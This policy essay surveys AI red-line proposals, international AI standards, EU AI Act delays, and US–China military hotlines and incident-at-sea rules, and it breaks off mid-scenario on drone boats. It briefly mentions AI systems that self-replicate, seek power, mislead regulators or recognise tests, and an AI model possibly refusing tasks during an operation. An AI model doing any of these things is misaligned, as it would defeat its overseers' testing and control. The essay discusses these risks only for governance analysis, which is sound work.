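Some scientists want governments to forbid certain AI systems altogether. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, produced a list in Beijing in March 2024. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
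- take actions to increase its power and influence unduly
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

A statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) proposes that governments register models and training runs above certain thresholds. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the statement's red lines. A country's access to global markets would depend on whether an international audit found that its rules met a common standard. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying, and Zhang Peng, head of the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According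 to IDAIS, Chinese officials reacted enthusiastically. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, the group called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two civil society groups launched in September 2025, has much wider support. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. It asks governments to agree on red lines with robust enforcement by the end of 2026 but leaves the exact lines to later talks. Its examples include AI control of nuclear launches, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, the uncontrolled release of hacking systems that could disrupt critical infrastructure, and systems that people could not shut down immediately.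 A treaty, national licences and an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would enforce the red lines.

The campaign also claims that the United States and China have agreed not to delegate launch authority or "critical command-and-control decisions" to AI. Their 2024 statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Some governments have adopted parts of the idea. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before release. They also proposed that UN members consider a new body that would check compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined a separate call that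 France organised on 9 November. They promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models, but *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) reports that the French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions.

The end-of-2026 deadline now looks out of reach. In November, Guterres was still asking states to create a framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, by the following year, The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. He leaves office at the end of December, according to the Los Angeles Times.

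### Objections to the red lines

Some of the Beijing lines are hard to enforce because they forbid a capability, and testing cannot prove that a model lacks a capability, especially if the model can recognise a test. The Beijing statement suggests quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs instead, but nobody can yet supply these for the behaviour of a large language model. Regulators who insisted on proof would therefore halt the most advanced development, which some supporters would welcome, while those who accepted ordinary test results could approve systems that later crossed a line.

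The wording is also vague, and regulators could argue for years about when a system has increased its power "unduly". The Global Call leaves definitions to scientists and diplomats for now, which makes it easier to sign but gives governments little to enforce. Other critics think the lists are too narrow, because a system far more capable than people might cause a catastrophe that no specific ban covers. Supporters reply that a ban on uncontrolled self-improvement would stop such a system earlier.

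Governments also have priorities besides safety. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in consultations before an AI governance dialogue in 2026, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The US representative emphasised adoption and economic growth. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may be politically feasible only after a crisis. That is plausible, since governments grounded the 737 MAX only after a second crash. It is also a reason to draft the rules beforehand, because governments will have little time to work out definitions during a crisis.

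Rival powers agreed to ban biological weapons during the Cold War, as the Global Call points out, but the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining it. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres similarly warns that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses in AI development will not solve the problem.

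Military use may be the greatest obstacle. The Beijing line on cyberattacks would forbid a type of system that armed forces are likely to want, and governments might exempt their own agencies, as the EU exempted military systems from its AI Act. The line on weapons of mass destruction is more likely to win agreement. The United States, China and Russia have all renounced biological weapons by treaty, and each has reason to fear terrorists who could make them with an AI model's help. The three countries could agree to keep such help out of publicly available models without giving up any weapon they acknowledge having.

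## International technical standards for AI

Regulators can enforce a ban on a dangerous AI capability only if they agree on how to describe a system and how to test it. Committees of specialists write these definitions and test methods into technical standards. The main committee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two Geneva organisations whose members are national standards bodies. According to ISO, SC 42 was created in 2017 and has its secretariat at the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). China is a full member.

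### From proposal to ballot

SC 42 has taken on project 24970, a standard for the logs that an AI system keeps. Such a project goes through five stages, and the Bureau of Indian Standards outlines most of them for its experts.

1. A majority of member countries approves the proposal. In a committee of this size, at least five countries must also supply experts.
2. Those experts write a working draft.
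3. National standards bodies comment on a committee draft. Each collects its comments from a "mirror committee" of companies, researchers and officials at home.
4. National bodies vote on a draft international standard. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, leaving out abstentions.
5. They vote again on the final draft under the same rule, unless the committee skips this step because the text has not changed in substance.

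Suppose 30 participating members and 10 other national bodies vote on the logging standard. Ten participating members vote against it and everyone else votes in favour. It passes, with 20 of 30 participating members in favour and 10 of 40 votes against, but one more vote against would defeat it.

The United States and China have one vote each, and neither has a veto, unlike in the CCW. A standard can therefore pass over a major power's objections, but that power doesn't have to use it, which is partly why governments tolerate the voting rule. Developing a standard usually takes about three years.

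### How a voluntary standard gains force

The EU's AI Act gives standards legal weight without making them compulsory. If the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, follows a "harmonised" European standard, regulators presume that it meets the legal duties the standard covers. A provider that uses another method has to prove that it complies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a standard gains this effect only after the Commission has checked it against the Act and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

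Purchase contracts can make a standard binding too, and companies often ask their suppliers for a certificate from an independent auditor.

Trade law also favours international standards. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a member that regulates a product must base its rules on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for its purpose. If China required its own log format in imported machines, another member could ask it to justify not using the ISO format. However, a government may cite national security to justify departing from the standard, and the agreement does not cover specifications for a government's own purchases. The agreement also covers goods, so it applies more clearly to a drone than to a model that customers use over the internet.

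### What the main standards establish

| Standard | Contents | What a company can show by using it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | Terms and concepts | It uses words in an agreed sense |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Requirements for managing AI in an organisation | An auditor has certified its management system |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Guidance on managing AI risks | It followed the guidance, for which there is no certificate |
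| ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) | Methods for measuring how well software classifies things | A comparable test result, but no pass mark |

NorwAI's *ISO/IEC standardization of AI* describes ISO/IEC 22989 as a basis for other standards and for communication between different groups. Its definition of autonomy differs from the one diplomats use. Under the standard, a system is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended area of use without outside control. A drone that searches a valley for rocket launchers cannot do that, so an engineer would call it highly automated. Under the description the Geneva expert group agreed on in September 2026, the same drone is an autonomous weapon.

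A company with a 42001 certificate has satisfied an auditor that it has an AI policy, names responsible people, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects problems. The certificate usually lasts three years, with annual checks, and covers only the activities the company submitted. The auditor does not test how a model behaves or set a maximum error rate. A maker of drone boats could be certified because it reviews the risk of a lost data link every quarter, even if its steering software has a fault that makes a boat ram another vessel. The certificate does make it more likely that somebody has looked for the fault and that investigators will find records.

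Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained such a certificate. The certificate could not settle the company's later dispute with the Pentagon, which was partly about whether Claude might refuse a task during an operation.

ISO/IEC 23894 adapts a general risk standard to AI and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, so two companies can follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same product. A standard with a minimum requirement for passing would be more useful to a rival government, but the limits of testing make such a standard harder to write.

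### Europe's late standards

The EU did not simply adopt 42001 for its AI Act. The EU's AI Office found in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the final law, according to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission had already asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, in May 2023 for new standards on high-risk systems. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Smith attributes the delays to the complexity of the standards, the search for consensus in an unusually large committee, and requirements in the Act that existing international work did not cover.

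In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the formal vote on a draft if national members had approved it in a public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. The two bodies would address comments from the enquiry only in the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned of damage to consensus and serious unintended consequences. Their concern is reasonable, since a fault that an expert reports during the enquiry could become part of the normal route to legal compliance before anyone corrects it.

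The first result was EN 18286, a quality management standard. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. That was nearly three and a half years after the Commission's request. The standard covers how a provider organises its work, documents its systems and controls them over their life cycle, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says "This standard changes everything." The other standards the Commission requested were still under development in October.

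The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems, citing late standards as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. The rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, are further behind. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested them by October 2026. The Commission recommends a code of practice instead, but companies that follow it are not presumed to comply with the law.

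### New bodies in Washington, New York and Shanghai

The US government is working on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as booking travel or changing files. In February 2026 a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a programme to help agents work securely for their users and with each other (NIST, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the programme covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity. If an agent broke into a foreign network during a crisis between governments, reliable records of who was running it could help to establish whether a state had ordered the intrusion. But an attacker would have good reason to avoid using a traceable identity,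 so the lack of one would prove little.

One group in NIST's AI consortium writes "zero drafts", early texts for standards bodies led by the private sector, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). NIST leaves the final decisions on the standards to those bodies.

Government testing institutes work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, to address the risks of advanced AI, according to ISED's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). It changed its name in December 2025, and MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) links the change to a new focus on testing methods. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South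 Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, but not China.

By its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, the network had completed its first guide to good practice, intended for independent evaluators. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers the choice of benchmarks, comparable settings and scoring, and ways to bring out a model's full abilities. These details can decide a result, since two institutes may report different abilities for the same model if one gives it ten attempts at a hacking task and the other gives it one. The Canadian institute argued separately that evaluators should publish their methods but withhold sensitive material, such as datasets on chemical weapons or cyberattacks. China could use such guidance without joining the network if its members chose to discuss it with Chinese testers.

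The United Nations has created two bodies that include both powers. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others. The panel's 40 experts write an annual assessment but do not recommend policies. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Neither body writes technical standards, and both mandates exclude military AI.

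China has founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. It proposed the body in July 2025, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among them but names no Western power. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

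At the time of the proposal, a Chinese official said the organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. It could become a rival source of standards, or it could mainly help poorer countries use the existing ones. The founding agreement's description of AI as "beneficial, safe and fair" is consistent with both possibilities.

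### The military gap

Most of these efforts do not cover the armed forces. The AI Act exempts both military and national security uses. Daily Sabah's *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence* reported that Britain, the EU and the United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024. The convention excludes national defence and lets its members exempt activities that protect national security. The same navigation software could therefore have to meet European rules in a commercial product but not on a navy's drone boat. A navy may still benefit from the civilian rules if it buys the commercial version.

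NATO partly fills this gap for its members through standardisation agreements. One of them, STANAG 4586, defines the interface between a drone and its control station, so that one ally can operate another's aircraft. In 2023 a NATO review board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI. Such standards help allies fight together, but China has no part in writing them and no right to check whether NATO members follow them.

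The IEEE, an international association of engineers, is more open, and both American and Chinese engineers can join. They do so as individuals or for their companies, so their agreement commits neither government. The IEEE has published a standard on fail-safe design for autonomous systems, and in 2024 its research group on defence issued a framework for human decisions over a weapon's whole life cycle.

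| Forum | United States | China | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | Yes | Yes | No dedicated work |
| Institute network | Yes | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Yes | Yes | Excluded |
| WAICO | No | Yes | No announced programme |
| NATO | Yes | No | Yes |
| IEEE | Engineers and companies | Engineers and companies | Some |
| CCW expert group | Yes | Yes | Autonomous weapons, but no technical standards |

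The two governments do not write technical standards for military AI together in any forum. SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, has the right members for this work, but the forum that covers weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva. Governments could ask civilian committees to write the technical parts, such as log formats, and leave questions about weapons to the CCW. Armed forces could then use the standards without discussing their equipment in an ISO meeting.

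### A civil aviation body or a nuclear agency for AI

Some researchers want a permanent organisation with more power than a standards committee. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed one modelled partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). It would certify countries that regulate civilian AI properly, and each country would supervise its own companies. Members would refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries and not sell those countries advanced chips.

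ICAO has 193 member states. Its council adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote, and members must notify ICAO where their own rules differ. ICAO audits national regulators and publishes information about their performance. It cannot ground an airline, but the United States and the EU both restrict airlines from countries with weak safety supervision, so a government that wants its airline to land abroad has a strong reason to comply.

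Aviation standards are easier to enforce at borders than AI standards. An aircraft has to land somewhere, where officials can inspect it or turn it away, while a user can download an open model from a country that nobody has certified. After a century of accident investigations, regulators also know much more about what makes an aircraft safe than about what makes an AI model safe. Airlines benefit when their foreign competitors fly safely, because a crash on any airline frightens passengers. AI companies have a weaker interest in their competitors' safety, but their governments also regard AI as a source of military power.

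ICAO's founding treaty also excludes military aircraft, but it requires governments to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their military ones. A similar clause for AI would require a navy to consider merchant ships and fishing boats when it sets the rules for its drones. The clause would be modest, but a navy could accept it without giving anyone access to its software.

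The other model often proposed for an international AI body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI argued that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need something like it, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea a month later. A UN advisory body considered an AI agency in 2024 but did not yet recommend creating one.

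The IAEA works because bombs require uranium or plutonium, which are rare, hard to produce and possible to weigh. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb, so inspectors know how much must not go missing. In return for accepting inspections, states also got help with civilian nuclear energy. AI has no equivalent material, although advanced chips come closest. Anyone who steals a model can also copy it in hours.

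Deciding who gets inspected is a greater difficulty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections only from states without nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open. An AI agency that followed this pattern would inspect countries that are far behind in AI but not American or Chinese military laboratories. To deal with the main danger, it would have to impose full inspections on its most powerful members, which the IAEA has never done.

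### Whether standards are the easiest place to agree

AI standards are technical and voluntary, and American and Chinese experts already sit on the same committee. Standards therefore seem an obvious place for rivals to start cooperating, though more so on definitions and methods of measurement than on limits to what a system may do.

Slow development is a serious problem for AI standards, because the three years from proposal to publication are longer than the commercial life of many models. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and officials approved its early customers one by one. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, noted that the government had no defined standards for what makes a model safe to release, but he still thought it was right to act. Officials in that position will use whatever test is available, and a published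 standard will often come too late to help them. Standards bodies can reduce the problem by specifying how to run and report a test, which changes slowly, and leaving pass marks to regulators, who can revise them every few months.

Companies have great influence because they employ most of the people who know how the systems work and can pay them to attend years of meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against lobbying, counted 143 members of the European AI committee in January 2025 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies. The European Ombudsman has examined a complaint about the committee's transparency and mix of experts. The American law firm Pillsbury (2026) says that institutions that take part early may shape standards before they affect procurement and supervision.

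Consumer groups do take part in writing standards. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents European consumers in standards work, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. Still, a company can gain from a weak standard, and sometimes from a late one. When the European standards fell behind schedule, businesses on both sides of the Atlantic called for a delay to the AI Act, according to IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* (2026). Public funding for independent experts would help more than another transparency rule.

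Rivalry between governments has blocked agreement on technical standards before, including those for wireless networks. In 2003 China announced that Wi-Fi equipment sold there would have to use a Chinese encryption method, WAPI. It suspended the rule the next year under American pressure. In 2006 the national members of ISO and the IEC rejected WAPI as an international standard and approved a rival method from the IEEE, and Chinese officials complained of unfair treatment. American trade restrictions have also disrupted standards work. After the United States put the Chinese company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, some American firms avoided standards meetings that Huawei attended because they feared breaking export rules. The US government had to issue an exemption in 2020 so that they could return.

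The United States and China still treat standards as a contest. The American programme on agents explicitly aims for US leadership in international standards bodies. Members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes China and Russia, have agreed to coordinate their technical standards for AI more closely, according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. A company whose patents or methods become the standard can earn money for years, so even a choice with no effect on safety can cause a dispute.

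The prospects for agreement are best where a standard already exists and neither country has much to gain. Large merchant ships must carry a voyage data recorder under rules of the International Maritime Organization, to which the United States and China both belong. The recorder stores the ship's position, speed, radar picture and rudder orders, with one copy in a capsule that floats free if the ship sinks. Warships are exempt. The US and Chinese navies could each fit such recorders to their drone boats and also record the autonomy software's commands. They would not need a new treaty, but they would have to decide beforehand how much of a recording to share with each other after a collision.

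## Hotlines and incident agreements between rival militaries

The recorder on a drone boat helps after a collision only if the other government is willing to wait for the recording. The boat's owner therefore has to reach that government within hours, explain what happened and persuade it to hold its fire, which is the purpose of a hotline. An incident agreement sets rules for how ships and aircraft behave near each other, to reduce collisions.

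### What a crisis call has to achieve

If a US Navy boat rammed a Chinese ship in the South China Sea, the Navy would have to complete eight steps before a call could ease tensions, and each of those steps has failed in the past.

| Step | A case in which it failed |
|---|---|
| Detect the event | In February 2009 a British and a French nuclear submarine collided in the Atlantic. The French navy at first thought its submarine had hit a container. |
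| Decide who may speak | In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. It admitted the accident two days later, although the two armies had a hotline. |
| Authenticate the caller | In November 2008 Pakistan reportedly put its air force on alert after a threatening call from a man posing as India's foreign minister. |
| Send the message | During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long letter from the Soviet leader. |
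| Translate it | In 1967 an American message opened with "Comrade Kosygin", on the advice of Soviet operators. The Soviet ambassador wondered if the president was mocking them. |
| Reach someone with authority | In January 1995 Norway gave notice of a research rocket, but the notice never reached Russia's radar crews, who reported a possible missile. |
| Be believed | In May 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. China rejected the explanation that planners had picked the wrong building. |
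| Get an answer | In April 2001 Chinese officials did not take American calls for hours after two military aircraft collided. |

Engineers have mostly made authentication and transmission reliable, but better equipment does little to help when an official is afraid to admit a mistake or a government does not want to talk.

In the first hour after the ramming, the Navy would not know the cause, but it could report when the boat lost its link, say that nobody had ordered the turn, and announce that every other drone boat in the area was stopping. The announcement would probably be the most persuasive of the three, because Chinese radar could confirm that the boats had stopped, and a navy planning a second attack would be reluctant to stop its boats.

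### Washington and Moscow

The Cuban missile crisis convinced both superpowers that they needed a faster link. They agreed on one in June 1963, and it opened on 30 August. It was a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone of popular culture. Written messages gave leaders time to think, and each side wrote in its own language so that the receiver's translators could work from the original. Operators tested the line every hour. Accidents, including one with a Danish bulldozer, cut the cable several times, and in 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite links.

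The United States and the Soviet Union first used their hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, later recalled that the Soviet message arrived at the Pentagon and that nobody had connected the line to the White House. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, then exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. Johnson told Kosygin that US aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate, so Soviet officers who saw them on radar had an explanation. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel kept advancing into Syria. An American diplomat checked the Russian text to confirm that "military" was the right translation, and Johnson moved warships towards Syria.

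The hotline mattered less in the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used it to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire, but he sent his most alarming message, a threat to act alone in Egypt, through his ambassador in Washington. American officials put their forces on higher alert before they replied. The hotline did little to bring about the peaceful outcome.

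The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988, exchange routine notices around the clock, for example about missile launches. Russia used this channel to warn Washington about half an hour before it fired a new type of missile at Ukraine in November 2024, according to the Kremlin, even though relations were very bad at the time. The channel has probably survived because it is routine and neither government makes a political concession by sending a notice.

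In June 2013 Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended the centres' work to cyber incidents and added a telephone line between a senior security official in each country. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the centres to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. No known attack on the vote count followed, but outsiders cannot tell whether the warning made a difference.

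### Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese presidents have had a hotline since 1998, and their defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008. The main difficulty has been getting the other side to answer calls.

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy surveillance aircraft near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft landed on the island without permission. US diplomats called Chinese officials for hours, but the ambassador did not meet a senior official until that evening. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. Chinese officials may have been unable to speak until their leaders had settled on an account of the collision, and those leaders depended on what the local command told them.

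On 4 February 2023, a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that Washington called a spy craft, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart. China's defence ministry refused, so a faster or more secure line would have made no difference. The ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

China had already cut back military contacts in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* describes this as a suspension of the hotline, but in its announcement China cancelled three series of talks, including those on safety at sea. The two governments agreed to resume contact in November 2023, but UA.News notes that they made limited use of the channel.

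Contacts since then have been irregular. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, held a video call in September 2024 with the general commanding China's Southern Theater Command, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Chief and US Pacific Command Head Reportedly Preparing* (2026). TRT World's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels to ease tensions* reports that in autumn 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate". Talks between commanders resumed only in late summer 2026, when Paparo met General Yang Zhibin in Canada. Yang leads the Eastern Theater Command, whose forces would deal with an incident in the Taiwan Strait.

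*Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the Washington research centre CNAS, suggests that China sees military links as a reward for less hostile American behaviour. The events of 2022 and 2023 fit that view. A link that depends on good relations is likely to fail in the crisis it was built for. The centres in Washington and Moscow, by contrast, kept exchanging notices during the war in Ukraine.

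### The military communication memorandum

The latest attempt to make contact more reliable is a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention. The two militaries had apparently not signed it by early December 2026.

Beijing made the plan public on 26 September, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two militaries had agreed to sign the memorandum "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* noted that the Chinese statement gave few details. According to China's defence ministry, the two militaries' working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between the two countries, but Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention the memorandum.

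The delay seems to come mainly from the American side. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), published on 3 December, attributes it to differing views within the US administration. ABC Color's *Estados Unidos y China negocian un acuerdo para prevenir crisis militares* (2026) adds that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about the memorandum's scope. One source said Beijing wanted to conclude it, while Washington was divided over whether to commit to even a "minimally useful" text. These accounts all rely on unnamed sources who spoke to one newspaper, the South China Morning Post, so the details are less certain than the number of reports suggests.

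Rank is another obstacle. A senior colonel led the Chinese delegation in November. A Chinese analyst quoted by Taiwan's United Daily News considers the working groups too junior for a crisis over Taiwan or nuclear weapons. Kommersant's *SCMP* likewise reports that existing arrangements suit only tactical incidents, such as an accidental collision. The two countries' top defence posts also do not match. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* notes that Washington has long avoided suggesting that China's defence minister is an appropriate counterpart for its own secretary. The minister does not command the forces, so an American secretary who reaches the minister may be speaking to someone who cannot order a ship to turn back. Command lies with the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs.

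A short memorandum could still help by naming the duty officers at each end, requiring a reply within an hour, even if only to confirm receipt, and committing both sides to keep the line open when one suspends other talks. China would find the last promise the hardest, because cutting military contact is an easy way to protest about Taiwan. At the same September summit, the two presidents agreed on a separate line for AI incidents.

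### The Incidents at Sea agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The USS Walker scraped against two Soviet ships on consecutive days in May 1967. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after passing low over an American aircraft carrier's group. The two navies responded with the Incidents at Sea agreement, signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972. Under its main rules, ships and aircraft must:

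- follow the international rules for preventing collisions
- stay well clear of the other side's ships and avoid manoeuvres that hinder its formations
- not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships
- not shine searchlights at the bridge of a passing ship
- use agreed signals to announce what they are about to do
- usually give three to five days' notice of exercises that could endanger shipping.

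Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances. The Americans refused, so captains had to judge for themselves what was safe.

Naval officers from both countries met every year to review the past year's incidents. They worked largely out of public view and kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the shooting down of a South Korean airliner in 1983. A captain who behaved recklessly knew that his own admirals might have to explain his conduct to the other navy.

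Political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones assessed the results in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985). According to the US Navy secretary at the time, serious incidents had fallen from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in 1982–83. The rules also worked in October 1973, when about 150 American and Soviet ships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious collision.

The agreement may not have caused all of that decline, and nobody can say how large its share was. It came at the height of détente, when relations were improving in other ways, and Soviet crews were also gaining experience on the open ocean. The figures come from one side and depend on what its officers counted as serious. CNAS reasonably concludes that the agreement reduced the number and severity of incidents but did not end them.

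The rules were weakest when a collision was deliberate. In February 1988 two Soviet ships bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters the Soviet Union claimed. Moscow disputed the Americans' right to sail there, and rules about signals and searchlights could not settle that dispute. The two governments resolved it separately in 1989 with a joint interpretation of the right of passage.

### The 2014 rules for US–China encounters

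The United States and China copied much of this approach in November 2014, when they agreed on rules of behaviour for encounters at sea. They added rules for the air in 2015.

| | US–Soviet agreement, 1972 | US–China rules, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary |
| Coast guards | Not covered | Not covered |
| Yearly review | Continued through several crises | Interrupted after August 2022 |
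| Dispute over access | Partly settled in 1989 | Unresolved |

The gap for coast guards matters because China often uses its coast guard to enforce its claims. The 2014 rules would not apply to the ramming in the South China Sea even if both vessels had crews. Some of the rules also make little sense for drones, such as the one saying aircrew should avoid "unfriendly physical gestures".

The yearly review has resumed. Officers met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, where they reviewed how both sides had applied the rules and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

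The rules have not reliably restrained pilots. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of US aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. It reported fewer after the summit that November. The rules were the same throughout, so Chinese policy better explains both the rise and the fall. Beijing's suspension of the reviews may have contributed to the rise, but the rise had begun about a year earlier.

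### A proposal for autonomous craft

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre argue for an autonomous incidents agreement in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). The risk they describe exists even when machines work as programmed. A captain given an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" can ignore part of it when circumstances change, while a program follows rules written weeks earlier. In a situation its programmers did not foresee, it may do something no commander would have wanted, and the other side will read that as a decision. Commanders who send autonomous craft into a disputed area therefore commit themselves in advance to the craft's programmed responses.

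Horowitz and Scharre took the 1972 agreement as their model, but the idea received little attention at first. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to test whether such an agreement was feasible. At a workshop held under the grant, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than on all previous days combined. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* revived the proposal in 2026, but no government has adopted it.

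The most detailed later version, a 2024 CNAS report, recommends amending the existing US–China rules instead of writing a new treaty, because both navies already accept them. The amendments would add standard signals for uncrewed craft, a way to show that the owner has lost control of a craft, and a ban on carrying nuclear weapons aboard. The report also suggests zones that armed uncrewed craft would not enter. The measures would cover remotely piloted craft as well as autonomous ones, which makes sense because an observer usually cannot tell them apart.

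CNAS also acknowledges that negotiations can use up trust, and that a government that catches its rival breaking a rule may feel entitled to retaliate. An agreement could then make a crisis worse. India and China had several agreements about their disputed border, yet their troops fought deadly clashes there in 2020. The agreements' limits on weapons may have reduced deaths, since the soldiers used clubs and fists instead of firearms.

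### Two drone boats in the Taiwan Strait

Suppose an American and a Chinese drone boat, both armed, approach each other head-on in the Taiwan Strait at 25 knots each.

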